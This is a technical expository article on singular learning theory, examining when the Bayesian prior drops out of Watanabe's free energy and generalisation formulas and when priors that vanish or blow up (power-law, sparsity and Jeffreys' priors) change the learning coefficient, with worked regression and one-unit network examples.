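# The Bayesian prior in singular learning theory: why it drops out with infinite data and when it still matters

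## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that describes Bayesian learning in models where many different parameter settings make the same predictions. Neural networks are the best-known example, and others include mixture models, hidden Markov models and matrix factorisations. Sumio Watanabe, a mathematician at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, developed the theory from about 2001 onwards using algebraic geometry. Some AI safety researchers have since adopted it as a possible account of what neural networks learn and when during training they learn it.

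A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a probability density φ(w) over the parameters w, chosen before seeing any data. The learner then obtains the posterior by reweighting the prior according to how well each w predicts the data. Two people with the same model and data can choose different priors and get different posteriors, so it matters how far the theory's results depend on the prior.

Joar Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) gives the usual explanation for why the prior drops out. It concerns a theorem about the learning coefficient λ, a number that is low for a parameter when many nearby parameters predict almost as well. In the limit of infinite data, parameters with low λ dominate the posterior. Skalse writes that this theorem "does not require any strong assumptions about the Bayesian prior". His reason, which he calls very loose, is that low-λ regions have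 more volume, and that volume eventually outweighs the other factors.

Skalse was criticising the theory, mainly over generalisation, so his remark is a concession. The theory's proponents had already made the same point. In *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) wrote that a prior which is non-zero on the best parameters "does not affect the relevant features of the volume". A footnote in the tutorial *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* treats the prior as a philosophical matter when data are finite and as irrelevant when they grow without limit, under reasonable conditions.

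The claim describes the theorem correctly. But the theorem compares terms that grow with the number of data points n, and an ordinary prior contributes a term that does not grow. The theorem does not specify how large n must be before the growing terms dominate. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, which otherwise accepts the mathematics, warns that in high-dimensional networks the theory's error at finite data could be exponentially large in something like the number of parameters. Skalse's sentence therefore does not establish whether the prior matters for a particular network and dataset.

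### Prior, posterior and evidence in a small regression

Suppose an analyst records n pairs (x, y). The inputs x have mean zero and variance one, and y is pure noise, normally distributed with variance one and unrelated to x. The analyst knows the noise variance but not that y is pure noise, and fits the line y = a + bx + noise. The parameter is w = (a, b), so the model has dimension d = 2. The prior is uniform on the square where a and b both run from −1 to 1.

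The likelihood of a parameter is the probability density it assigns to the observed y values. With normal noise, a smaller sum of squared errors means a higher likelihood. The posterior is the prior multiplied by the likelihood, rescaled so that its total is one. The total before rescaling is the evidence, which is the likelihood averaged over the prior. It measures how well the model and prior together predict the data without first choosing a single line. The free energy Fₙ is minus the natural logarithm of the evidence, so lower is better. If one model's free energy is 2.3 lower than another's, its evidence is about ten times as large.

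All of these quantities depend on the sample. The theory also needs one that does not, which is K(w), the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the model at w. This is the average, over fresh data, of the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the probability under w. In a regression with unit normal noise, it is half the mean squared difference between the true function and the fitted one. The true function here is zero, so K(a, b) = ½(a² + b²). The optimal set is the set of parameters with K(w) = 0, which for the straight line is the single point a = b = 0. When no parameter reproduces the truth exactly, one subtracts the minimum of K so that the best available parameters still have a value of zero.

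A Bayesian predicts by averaging the predictions of all lines, weighted by the posterior. The generalisation loss is the expected negative log-probability that this averaged prediction assigns to a new data point. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, notes that the expected generalisation loss after n points equals the expected increase in free energy when point n + 1 is added. Free energy is thus a running total of prediction losses, including the early ones, when the learner had little information beyond the prior.

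### Regular and singular models

The straight-line model is regular, meaning that different parameters give different predictions and the Fisher information matrix is positive in every direction. This matrix measures how sharply the predictions respond to small changes in the parameters. At an optimal parameter it is the curvature of K, so K looks like a bowl with one lowest point.

Classical statistics works well when the loss is bowl-shaped around its minimum. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives a short version of the argument. After n data points, the posterior is concentrated in a ball of radius about 1/√n around the best parameter. The prior mass of that ball is of order n^(−d/2), and minus its logarithm is (d/2) log n. This is the complexity penalty in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Schwarz introduced in 1978. The BIC approximates the free energy by the misfit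 of the best parameter plus (d/2) log n. Each parameter adds half of log n, so the penalty for the two-parameter line is log n, or about 9.2 when n is 10,000.

The next model has the same data, two parameters and uniform prior, but its formula is y = (a + b)x + noise, so only the sum of the parameters affects the predictions. K becomes ½(a + b)², which is zero along the whole line a + b = 0, so the optimal set is that line. Replacing a + b with a single parameter would remove this redundancy.

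The model y = abx + noise is harder to repair. Its K = ½a²b² is zero whenever either parameter is zero, so the optimal set is a cross made of the two axes. *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* (2023) works through a standard textbook example of Watanabe's that replaces abx with a·tanh(bx), a neural network with one hidden unit. Its K is zero on the same cross. At the centre of the cross, every second derivative of K is zero, so counting curved directions would give the model an effective dimension of zero there. That is wrong, because moving diagonally away from the centre changes the predictions.

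Both of these models are singular. The BIC argument fails for them because it fits a Gaussian to the posterior and divides by the determinant of the curvature matrix, which is zero. *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models* (Rao, 2026) measured the resulting error in linear regressions with redundant parameters. This family includes the straight valley, and its evidence has an exact formula. Rao fixed the number of parameters d at six, varied the number r of directions that affect the predictions from one to six, and computed the evidence at sample sizes from 50 upwards. BIC underestimated the log evidence by an amount that grew like ((d − r)/2) log n, and the error disappeared when r reached six. For the two-parameter valley above, the error is ½ log n, so at n = 10,000 BIC underestimates the evidence by a factor of about 100.

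### The learning coefficient as a volume

What replaces d/2 is a measure of how much of the prior lies close to the optimal set. Let v(ε) be the prior mass of all parameters with K(w) below ε. As ε goes to zero, Watanabe's theory gives

v(ε) ≈ C · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

for some constant C. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, which algebraic geometers know as the real log canonical threshold, or RLCT. The whole number m is its multiplicity. For the three regressions one can work out the prior mass directly.

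| Model | K(a, b) | Optimal set | Prior mass with K below 0.005 | Prior mass with K below 0.00005 | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + bx | ½(a² + b²) | one point | 0.79% | 0.0079% | 1 | 1 |
| (a + b)x | ½(a + b)² | a line | 9.8% | 1.0% | ½ | 1 |
| abx | ½a²b² | a cross | 33% | 5.6% | ½ | 2 |

For the bowl, the parameters with K below ε fill a disc of radius √(2ε), whose area is proportional to ε. In d dimensions the disc becomes a ball with volume proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2, the classical value. In a straight valley with c constrained directions, each one confines the parameter to a width proportional to √ε, while the free directions contribute a factor that does not depend on ε. The mass therefore shrinks like ε^(c/2), and λ = c/2. Murfet and colleagues show that the curvatures of the valley walls change only the constant in front, not the exponent.

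The cross has the same exponent as the valley because each arm is a valley along most of its length. The strip of good parameters widens near the centre, and adding up this widening contributes the factor log(1/ε), so m = 2. Other shapes can have a lower exponent. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) compares the bowl w₁² + w₂², where λ is 1, with the function w₁²w₂⁴, where λ is ¼. It also interprets λ, when m = 1, as the number of extra bits needed to specify a parameter closely enough to halve an error that is already small. The bowl needs one bit per halving, and the valley needs half a bit.

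λ depends on the true distribution as well as on the model. If the true slope in the third regression were ½ instead of zero, the cross would be replaced by two smooth curves on which ab = ½, and m would fall to 1. The prior is also part of the definition because v(ε) is a prior mass, which is why *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) attaches the coefficient to a "model-truth-prior triplet". Watanabe's assumptions, as listed in *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019), require the prior to be the product of a non-negative analytic function, which may be zero in places, and a positive differentiable one. If the prior is positive on the optimal set, λ has the value determined by the geometry of K, but a prior that vanishes there may change it.

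### The free energy formula

Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, describes the free energy formula for singular models as a generalisation of BIC in which the RLCT stands in for half the number of parameters. In full, it reads

Fₙ = n·Lₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + Oₚ(1).

Here w₀ is any optimal parameter and Lₙ(w₀) is its average negative log-likelihood on the sample, so the first term is the misfit that remains even at the best parameter. The second term is the complexity penalty, and the third slightly reduces that penalty for crossings like the one in the third regression. Oₚ(1) covers everything that stays bounded in probability as n grows. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) gives the formula in the same form. When λ = d/2 and m = 1, the formula reduces to the classical expansion behind BIC.

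The same coefficient λ appears in the expected generalisation loss, which is the loss of the best parameter plus λ/n, up to smaller terms. This fits with free energy being a running total of prediction losses, since λ log(n + 1) − λ log n is close to λ/n.

An ordinary prior affects the free energy through the bounded remainder, or constant-order term. Rao's exact formula shows this for the straight valley. If a and b have independent normal priors with mean zero and a common standard deviation, making that standard deviation ten times larger raises the free energy by log 10, or about 2.3, for large n. This increase doesn't depend on n, while the complexity penalty ½ log n grows from 4.6 at ten thousand data points to 6.9 at a million. The prior's share of the total therefore shrinks, but slowly, because the penalty grows only logarithmically.

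Skalse's version of the claim, about which parameters dominate, follows from applying the formula to one region at a time. Levine explains that when the integral is restricted to a small neighbourhood of a single optimal parameter, the expansion holds with that neighbourhood's own exponent, the local learning coefficient. If two neighbourhoods both contain perfect fits and have coefficients of ½ and ¼, each with multiplicity 1, the posterior odds in favour of the second grow like n^(1/4). With ten thousand data points, this factor is ten, and it multiplies a constant that depends partly on how much prior mass each neighbourhood had.

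## How the prior drops out of the leading terms

### A bound that holds at every sample size

A change of prior can move the free energy only by a limited amount, and a short calculation gives the limit. Take two priors φ₁ and φ₂ on the same parameters, and suppose that the ratio φ₁(w)/φ₂(w) lies between two positive numbers c₁ and c₂ at every w. The evidence Z is the integral of the likelihood times the prior, and the likelihood is never negative. Swapping φ₂ for φ₁ therefore multiplies every piece of the integral by something between c₁ and c₂, and the total changes by a factor in the same range:

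c₁Z₂ ≤ Z₁ ≤ c₂Z₂, and so −log c₂ ≤ F₁ − F₂ ≤ −log c₁.

The inequality holds exactly for every sample size n, for both regular and singular models, and whether or not the model contains the true distribution.

In the regressions above, the prior was uniform on the square where a and b run from −1 to 1. Suppose a second analyst instead uses a standard normal prior for each parameter, cut off at the edges of the square and rescaled. This prior is 1.37 times as dense as the uniform one at the centre of the square and half as dense at the corners, so whatever the data, the second analyst's free energy is at most 0.69 higher and at most 0.31 lower than the first's. The complexity penalty for the straight line is 9.2 at n = 10,000 and grows with n.

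It follows that if the free energy formula holds for one prior, it holds with the same λ and m for every prior within a bounded ratio of it. Drton, Gross and colleagues (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis*, use this fact for a model that explains p observed variables by k hidden factors. A smooth prior that is positive everywhere has an upper bound and a positive lower bound on any compact (closed and bounded) set of parameters, so its exact form has no effect on the learning coefficient. Their formula for a typical truth with r factors accordingly contains no prior:

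λ = [p(k + 2) + r(p − k + 1)]/4.

With ten variables, three factors in the model and one in the truth, λ is 14.5, whereas BIC would use 18.5.

The same reasoning applies to anything that changes the evidence by a bounded factor. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, apply it to the Solomonoff distribution. This distribution gives each string of bits a probability equal to the total weight of all programs whose output begins with that string, where a program of length ℓ has weight 2^(−ℓ). They construct a single program that divides the parameter space into ever finer cells and samples from the model. The probability it gives to any dataset is within a factor of e^(π²/6), about 5.2, of the Bayesian evidence. The free energy formula therefore becomes an upper bound on the Solomonoff code length, with the same λ and m. The program must include code for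 computing the prior mass of each cell, so a complicated prior makes it longer, but the number of extra bits doesn't depend on the amount of data.

The bound does not depend on n, but it can grow with the number of parameters. In the example, each parameter contributes a ratio between 0.71 and 1.17, and for independent parameters these ratios multiply. With a million parameters, the bound on the difference between the free energies would be 344,000.

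### From prior mass to the zeta function

The bounded-ratio argument shows that many priors share one λ, but it does not produce the value of λ or explain why the penalty grows like log n. Watanabe's proof does both. It is easiest to follow first with the sampling noise left out, so that K(w) stands in for the average log-likelihood ratio on the sample:

Z(n) = ∫ e^(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw.

Parameters with K(w) above some fixed δ contribute at most e^(−nδ) to this integral. This bound shrinks faster than any power of 1/n, so two priors can differ by any factor far from the optimal set without affecting the leading terms.

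Near the optimal set, the integral depends on the prior only through v(t), the prior mass of parameters with K(w) below t. Grouping parameters by their value of K turns Z(n) into ∫ e^(−nt) v′(t) dt, where v′ is the derivative of v. Watanabe studies this integral through another one, the zeta function

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw = ∫ t^z v′(t) dt.

Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, explains that Z(n) is the Laplace transform of v′ and ζ(z) is its Mellin transform, so each determines the other. For example, if v(t) = t^λ for t between 0 and 1, then Z(n) is close to a constant times n^(−λ), and ζ(z) = λ/(z + λ). This ζ(z) has a pole, a point where it becomes infinite, at z = −λ. The position of the pole thus gives the exponents of both the prior mass and the evidence. If the denominator is (z + λ)^m, the pole has order m, and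 the evidence gains a factor of (log n)^(m−1).

For z = −s with s positive, K(w)^(−s) is very large near the optimal set, and its integral is finite for small s and infinite for large s. *On Higher-Order Geometric Refinements of Classical Covariance Asymptotics* (2026) defines the learning coefficient as the value of s where this change occurs. An ordinary prior stays between two positive constants, so multiplying the integrand by it cannot change whether the integral is finite, and therefore cannot move the pole.

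### Resolution of singularities

Finding the pole is easy when K is a product of powers of the coordinates, because the integral then splits into one-dimensional integrals. K rarely has that form near a singularity, but in 1964 Heisuke Hironaka proved that a change of variables can always give it that form. Watanabe's argument is based on this theorem, called resolution of singularities.

In the version Watanabe uses, there is a map w = g(u) from a new space, covered by finitely many coordinate patches, to the original parameters. The map is one-to-one away from the optimal set. On each patch,

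K(g(u)) = u₁^(2k₁) u₂^(2k₂) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d)

φ(g(u)) |g′(u)| = b(u) |u₁^(h₁) u₂^(h₂) ⋯ u_d^(h_d)|.

Here |g′(u)| is the Jacobian, the factor by which the map stretches or shrinks volume. The exponents k_j and h_j are whole numbers, possibly zero, and b(u) is a positive function. If the prior is positive on the optimal set, the h_j come entirely from the Jacobian. A prior that vanishes there can add to them.

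For example, substituting a = u₁ and b = u₁u₂ into the bowl K = a² + b² gives K = u₁²(1 + u₂²), with Jacobian |u₁|. On the patch where u₂ lies between −1 and 1, the factor 1 + u₂² lies between 1 and 2, so it does not affect the pole. This leaves k₁ = 1 and h₁ = 1. A second patch, with a and b exchanged, covers the remaining directions and gives the same exponents.

On a single patch, if b(u) is constant and each coordinate runs from 0 to 1, the zeta function is a constant times the product of the factors 1/(2k_j z + h_j + 1). Each coordinate with k_j above zero produces a pole at z = −(h_j + 1)/(2k_j). The rightmost pole determines the leading behaviour, so

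λ = the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) over all coordinates and all patches,

and m is the largest number of coordinates that attain this value together on one patch. For the bowl, λ is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, in agreement with the disc calculation. Many different maps g resolve the same K, but all of them lead to the same λ and m.

Watanabe works through a less obvious case, a neural network with three parameters for which K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. The resolution has four patches, whose smallest ratios are 1, 1, ¾ and ¾. Hence λ = ¾, and m = 1 because only one coordinate reaches ¾ in each of the last two patches. The complexity penalty is therefore ¾ log n, half the BIC value of (3/2) log n.

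A positive smooth prior enters through b(u), which need not be constant. Watanabe splits b(u) into two parts: its value where the coordinates that attain the minimum are all zero, and the difference from that value. The difference vanishes when those coordinates are zero, so each piece of it contains at least one extra power of one of them. The extra power raises the corresponding h_j, which moves the pole to the left if m is 1 and lowers its order if m is larger. The difference therefore cannot affect the leading term. The first part is positive, so the leading term cannot cancel. The prior changes the coefficient of the pole but not its position or order.

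Lin proves in a lemma that multiplying the prior by any smooth function that is positive at a point leaves λ and m at that point unchanged, because the exponents k_j and h_j do not depend on that function. He also shows that the coefficient for the whole parameter set is the smallest of the local coefficients. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* points out that uniform and Gaussian priors on a compact set are both positive smooth functions.

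### The free energy and the generalisation loss

K(w) is the true average of the log ratio f(x, w) = log(p(x|w₀) / p(x|w)), where w₀ is an optimal parameter. A real dataset gives only the sample average, Kₙ(w), which differs from K(w) by sampling error. Close to the optimal set, this error is as large as K itself. Watanabe needs the ratio of the error to the square root of K, but this ratio is 0/0 on the optimal set, and near a singularity its value depends on the direction of approach.

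Resolution removes this difficulty too. In the new coordinates, writing u^k for the product of the powers u_j^(k_j), f is divisible by u^k, and

nKₙ(g(u)) = n u^(2k) − √n u^k ξₙ(u).

The random function ξₙ(u) is well defined everywhere, including on the optimal set, and converges to a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. Setting t = n u^(2k) turns the right-hand side into t − √t ξₙ(u), in which n no longer appears explicitly. The change of variable instead brings out a factor in front of the integral:

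Zₙ ≈ e^(−nLₙ(w₀)) · (log n)^(m−1) / n^λ · ∫∫ t^(λ−1) e^(−t + √t ξₙ(u)) dt du*.

The measure du* covers only the parts of the optimal set that attain λ and m, and b(u) is one of the weights in it. Taking minus the logarithm gives

Fₙ = nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + χₙ,

where χₙ is minus the logarithm of the double integral, up to an error that vanishes as n grows. It is random, but its distribution settles down to a limit. This is the constant-order term, and the prior appears in it through b(u). If an analyst doubles the prior density along the relevant part of the optimal set and takes the mass from elsewhere, the free energy eventually falls by log 2, or 0.69, and the terms in log n and log log n stay the same.

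The λ/n term in the expected generalisation loss comes, as before, from subtracting successive free energies. The same subtraction turns −(m − 1) log log n into about −(m − 1)/(n log n), and it cancels the limiting constant, including the prior's contribution. Write L(w₀) for the expected loss of the best parameter. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique*, give the result in this form:

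E[Gₙ] = L(w₀) + λ/n − (m − 1)/(n log n) + smaller terms.

For the crossing, where λ = ½ and m = 2, the first correction adds about 0.00005 to the excess loss at n = 10,000, and the second subtracts about 0.00001.

Subtraction alone does not prove this, because a remainder can tend to zero and still change by more than 1/n from one sample size to the next. Watanabe proves the λ/n term by computing the generalisation loss directly from the rescaled posterior.

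### The crossing under two priors

The function K = a²b², where a and b run from 0 to 1, is simple enough that we can work out every step. It is already a product of powers, with k₁ = k₂ = 1 and h₁ = h₂ = 0. Both coordinates give the ratio ½, so λ = ½ and m = 2. Under the uniform prior, the zeta function is 1/(2z + 1)², with a pole of order two at z = −½.

In *Evidence bounds in singular models*, Bhattacharya, Pati and Plummer (2020) reach the same exponents without complex analysis. They treat K as a random variable by drawing the parameters from the prior. When a is uniform between 0 and 1, −log a² has an exponential distribution with rate ½, and the same is true of b. Their sum, −log K, therefore has a gamma distribution with rate λ = ½ and shape m = 2. The prior mass with K below ε is the probability that this gamma variable exceeds log(1/ε), which is √ε(1 + ½ log(1/ε)). In the general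 case the coordinates have different rates, and the slowest-decaying exponentials dominate the tail. Bhattacharya and colleagues use this to bound the noise-free evidence above and below by constants times (log n)^(m−1)/n^λ. They also show that multiplying the prior by an analytic function that is nonzero at the singular point does not change the order of the evidence.

Now replace the uniform prior by a standard normal prior for each parameter, cut off at 0 and 1. The integral over one parameter becomes

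1.17 × [1/(2z + 1) − 1/(2(2z + 3)) + …],

and the zeta function is its square. Expanding the normal density in powers of a² has created new poles at −3/2, −5/2 and so on, all to the left of the old one. The pole at −½ still has order two, but its leading coefficient is 1.37 times as large.

With the sampling noise left out, the evidence for large n is approximately

uniform prior: 0.443 (log n + 1.96)/√n

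normal prior: 0.443 × 1.37 (log n + 1.08)/√n.

| n | ½ log n − log log n | Free energy, uniform prior | Free energy, normal prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.78 | 1.23 | 1.07 |
| 10,000 | 2.38 | 3.01 | 2.78 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.28 | 4.96 | 4.71 |

The gap between the two priors grows from 0.17 to 0.25 and approaches 0.31, the logarithm of 1.37. It never exceeds the bound given by the bounded-ratio inequality. Convergence is slow because the constants 1.96 and 1.08 are not negligible compared with log n, which is only 13.8 at a million data points.

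### What the theorem assumes

Watanabe lists four conditions for the free energy formula, in addition to independent data from a single distribution.

The parameter set must be compact, with a boundary defined by finitely many analytic inequalities. A Gaussian prior on unbounded weights does not meet this condition, and the usual remedy is to restrict the weights to a large box. The bounded-ratio argument also depends on this restriction. Normal priors with standard deviations of 1 and 2 differ by bounded factors on a box, but not on the whole line. At a weight of 10, the wider prior is already about 10¹⁶ times as dense.

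The boundary can affect λ. Lin integrates xy² over two small triangles that meet at the origin, using a uniform density on both. The exponent is 2/3 on the triangle where x ≤ y and ½ on the one where y ≤ x. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* observes that in polynomial networks one can rescale weights without changing the function. The optimal parameters therefore extend to infinity and always meet the boundary of a compact set, where this effect can arise.

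The log-likelihood ratio f(x, w) must be analytic in w, meaning that a convergent power series represents it near each point, and it must have finite moments up to at least the sixth. Hironaka's theorem requires analyticity. Networks with tanh units satisfy this condition, but networks with kinked units, such as ReLUs, may not. Watanabe notes that the theory also covers a non-analytic K if it is the product of an analytic function and a positive one.

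As before, the prior is assumed to be a non-negative analytic function times a positive smooth one. λ takes the value determined by K alone as long as such a prior is positive near the part of the optimal set where the smallest ratio occurs.

The last condition is relatively finite variance. Near the optimal set, the mean square of f must be no larger than a constant times K(w). So as w approaches an optimal parameter, the noise in comparing the two must shrink along with their average difference. The proof uses this condition where it divides f by u^k. The condition holds if some parameter reproduces the true distribution, or if the model is regular.

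*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the formula to reinforcement learning, where the data do not all come from one distribution. This extension needs an analogue of the variance condition.

### When no parameter reproduces the truth

Most models of real data are wrong in some respect, so in practice K usually stays above zero before the shift. If the model is regular, the formula doesn't change. If it is singular, the formula still holds under the variance condition, with L(w₀) now above the entropy of the truth. But this condition fails in general when a singular model cannot represent the truth.

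Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, describes this situation by cutting the prior into finitely many smooth pieces, each covering one region of parameters. Region k has its own lowest loss L(w_k) and its own coefficient λ_k. With sampling noise left out, the free energy is

Fₙ = min over k of [nL(w_k) + λ_k log n] + O(log log n).

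The region that attains the minimum can change as n grows. A region with a low λ_k may attain it at first, but a region with a lower loss must replace it once n is large enough. The prior mass of each region affects only the remainder.

Sampling noise becomes important when two regions have equally low loss but make different predictions. Nagayasu and Watanabe prove that the variance condition must fail in this case. If w₁ and w₂ are optimal parameters from the two regions, the average log-likelihood ratio between them is zero. The condition would force the average square of that ratio to be zero as well, so the two distributions would be identical, which contradicts the assumption that their predictions differ.

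In this example, the true function is a trapezoid that rises from 0 to 1, stays flat and falls back to 0 as x goes from −2 to 2. The model is a single sigmoid curve, σ(ax + b), which can rise or fall but not both. The best fits are a rising curve with a = 5.13 and a falling one with a = −5.13, both with b = 7.71. By symmetry, they have exactly the same expected loss.

On any particular sample, one of the two curves fits better by chance, and the difference in total log-likelihood is of order √n. The posterior favours the lucky one. Averaged over samples, this gives

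E[Fₙ] = nL(w₀) − μ√n + λ̂ log n − (m̂ − 1) log log n + O(1).

For two optimal distributions, μ is the standard deviation of their log-likelihood ratio on one data point, divided by √(2π). The coefficient λ̂ is the average of the regional coefficients, weighted by the probability that each region contains the optimal distribution that happens to fit the sample best, and m̂ is the average of the multiplicities with the same weights. If the generalisation loss has an expansion of this kind, its leading correction is −μ/(2√n) instead of λ/n.

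The prior still contributes only a constant-order term to the free energy. Its influence on the choice between the two distributions also fades, but here because random variation in the log-likelihood ratio outgrows it, not because of the learning coefficient. If the log-likelihood ratio has a standard deviation of 1 per data point, the log posterior odds after 10,000 points have a standard deviation of about 100. A prior preference of a hundred to one shifts those log odds by 4.6. At that sample size, a difference of ½ between the learning coefficients shifts them by the same amount.

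## Priors that change the learning coefficient

Because λ is the exponent of a prior mass, it can change when the prior density falls to zero or grows without limit on the optimal set. Watanabe therefore defines λ for the pair of K and the prior.

*Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (Jin, 2026), which applies the theory to economic agents who learn from data, defines the local learning coefficient by plain volume, without weighting by the prior, so the coefficient doesn't depend on the prior. The theorem that links the coefficient to the posterior instead requires the prior to have a smooth density that is positive everywhere. For densities that may vanish, a footnote substitutes a "prior-weighted learning coefficient". Two priors that vanish in the same places and at the same rate share this coefficient, but it may differ from the uniform prior's.

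For the same K, raising the prior density cannot raise λ, and if λ stays the same, it cannot lower m. *Blow-up Algorithm for Sum-of-Products Polynomials and Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (Hirose, 2023) lists this among the standard properties of λ. Multiplying the density by a positive constant changes neither λ nor m, so only the density's shape near the optimal set matters.

### Power laws on the crossing

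In the regression y = ax + noise with a true slope of zero, K = ½a². Suppose a lies between −1 and 1 and has a prior density proportional to |a|^α. The density has a finite integral only if α > −1, and α = 0 gives the uniform prior. The prior probability that |a| < s is s^(α+1), and K < ε when |a| < √(2ε), so v(ε) = (2ε)^((α+1)/2) and λ = (α + 1)/2. At n = 10,000, the complexity penalty λ log n is 4.6 under the uniform prior, 9.2 when α = 1 and 2.3 when α = −½.

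These differences appear only if the true slope is zero. If it is ½, each of these priors has a positive, finite density there, so λ is ½ for all of them.

The model y = abx + noise, whose optimal set is a cross, has two parameters for the prior to act on. Hirose proves a product rule for such cases. When K and the prior both split into a factor for a and a factor for b, λ is the smaller of the two separate coefficients, and m is the sum of the two multiplicities if the coefficients are equal. With density |a|^α for a and a uniform density for b,

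λ = min((α + 1)/2, ½).

A negative α lowers λ, but a positive α leaves it at ½. The positive power removes prior mass from the arm where a = 0, while the arm where b = 0 keeps an ordinary density along most of its length and still has the exponent ½. Only m changes, from 2 to 1. To raise λ, the prior has to vanish along both arms. By symmetry one can do the calculation with a and b between 0 and 1:

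| Prior density proportional to | Prior mass with K below 0.005 | Prior mass with K below 0.00005 | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (uniform) | 33% | 5.6% | ½ | 2 |
| 1/√a | 53% | 19% | ¼ | 1 |
| a | 19% | 2.0% | ½ | 1 |
| ab | 5.6% | 0.10% | 1 | 2 |

Every parameter on the cross gives the same predictions for this model, so it hardly matters which arm the posterior prefers. In other models it does. Jin's running example is a worker who explains a poor career by her ability q and her circumstances c, both between 0 and 1, with

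K = ½q²[(c − d)² + (q − c)²]

for some constant d strictly between 0 and 1. K is zero on the line q = 0, where she has no ability, and at the single point q = c = d, where she has ability but her circumstances exactly cancel it. The line has coefficient ½ and the point has coefficient 1, so under any smooth positive prior she ends up blaming her ability. Suppose instead that her prior density is proportional to q², because she finds very low ability implausible. The coefficient of the line rises to 3/2, that of the point stays at 1, and she ends up blaming her circumstances. Her prior density is zero only at q = 0, and it still gives positive probability to every interval of ability around zero.

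Watanabe's conditions cover the density q² but not fractional or negative powers such as 1/√a. Substituting a = s² brings that case within the theorem. If s has a uniform prior between 0 and 1, then a has a density proportional to 1/√a, and K becomes ½s⁴b², which is analytic. Apart from the factor ½, this is the function w₁²w₂⁴. Lau and colleagues give λ = ¼ for that function, which agrees with the table. A density that is infinite at a point in one set of coordinates can thus be uniform in another. Smooth changes of coordinates with smooth inverses preserve the distinction between ordinary and extraordinary priors, but squaring has no smooth inverse at zero.

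### Sparsity priors

Statisticians who expect most coefficients in a regression to be zero often use priors that favour small values. The learning coefficient λ depends on how the prior density behaves as the regression coefficients approach zero, so a prior with a visibly sharp peak there may leave λ unchanged.

The Laplace prior, with density proportional to e^(−|a|/s) for a fixed scale s, has a corner at zero but is finite there. On a bounded interval, its ratio to the uniform density stays between two positive constants, so λ is still ½ for a single slope. The horseshoe prior's density grows like log(1/|a|) near zero. This growth is too slow to change λ, but it multiplies the prior mass near zero by a logarithmic factor and raises m from 1 to 2. Another common prior draws a from a normal distribution whose variance has a gamma distribution with shape κ. If κ is below ½, the density of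 a near zero is proportional to |a|^(2κ−1), and λ equals κ.

A spike-and-slab prior can reduce the learning coefficient λ all the way to zero. It puts probability p on the slope being exactly zero and spreads the rest over other values. If the true slope is zero, the near-optimal parameters always have at least p of the prior mass, so λ is zero. The complexity penalty is then at most −log p at every sample size, or 0.69 when p = ½. This prior has no density at zero, so it falls outside Watanabe's assumptions, but the bound follows directly from keeping only the spike in the integral for the evidence.

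### Jeffreys' prior

Jeffreys' prior has the opposite effect. Harold Jeffreys proposed it so that two analysts who parametrise the same model differently would still give the same probability to the same set of distributions. Its density is proportional to √det I(w), where I(w) is the Fisher information matrix, so the density is high where small changes in the parameters alter the predictions a great deal. At a singular parameter, some change in the parameters has no first-order effect on the predictions, so the determinant and the prior are both zero.

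As Watanabe notes, λ is then at least d/2, the value the BIC uses for every model. Hirose compares this with the case where the prior is positive at some optimal parameter inside the parameter set, in which λ is at most d/2.

Informally, the lower bound holds because Jeffreys' prior measures how many distinguishable distributions a region of parameters contains, and a large set of parameters that give almost the same distribution gets little weight. Distributions whose divergence from the truth is below ε lie within a distance of about √ε from it. A d-dimensional family has volume at most of order ε^(d/2) within that distance, however many parameters represent those distributions.

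The network with one hidden unit, y = a·tanh(bx) + noise, makes it possible to check this by hand. Let the true function be zero. The output changes with a at the rate tanh(bx) and with b at the rate ax(1 − tanh²(bx)). For small b these two rates are approximately

b(x − b²x³/3) and a(x − b²x³).

To first order both are multiples of x, so changing a and changing b have nearly the same effect on the function. The determinant measures how far the two rates are from being proportional, and only the difference in their cubic terms contributes:

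det I ≈ (4/9) a²b⁶ (E[x²]E[x⁶] − E[x⁴]²).

If x has a standard normal distribution, the last bracket is 15 − 9 = 6, and the square root of the determinant is about 1.6·|a||b|³. Jeffreys' prior is therefore approximately proportional to |a||b|³ near the origin, where K is approximately ½a²b². The product rule gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1 for a and (3 + 1)/2 = 2 for b, so λ is the smaller value, 1, with m = 1. The arm a = 0 has the same exponent away from the origin, because the prior there is proportional to |a| and K is proportional to a².

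Under a uniform prior, λ was ½ and m was 2. Switching to Jeffreys' prior raises the growing terms of the free energy at n = 10,000 from 2.4 to 9.2, and doubles the leading term of the excess prediction loss from 1/(2n) to 1/n. If the truth were a tanh curve, such as the one with a = b = 1, both priors would give λ = 1. Jeffreys' prior thus removes the advantage that a singular model has when the truth is simpler than the model, with no compensating gain in the leading terms in other cases.

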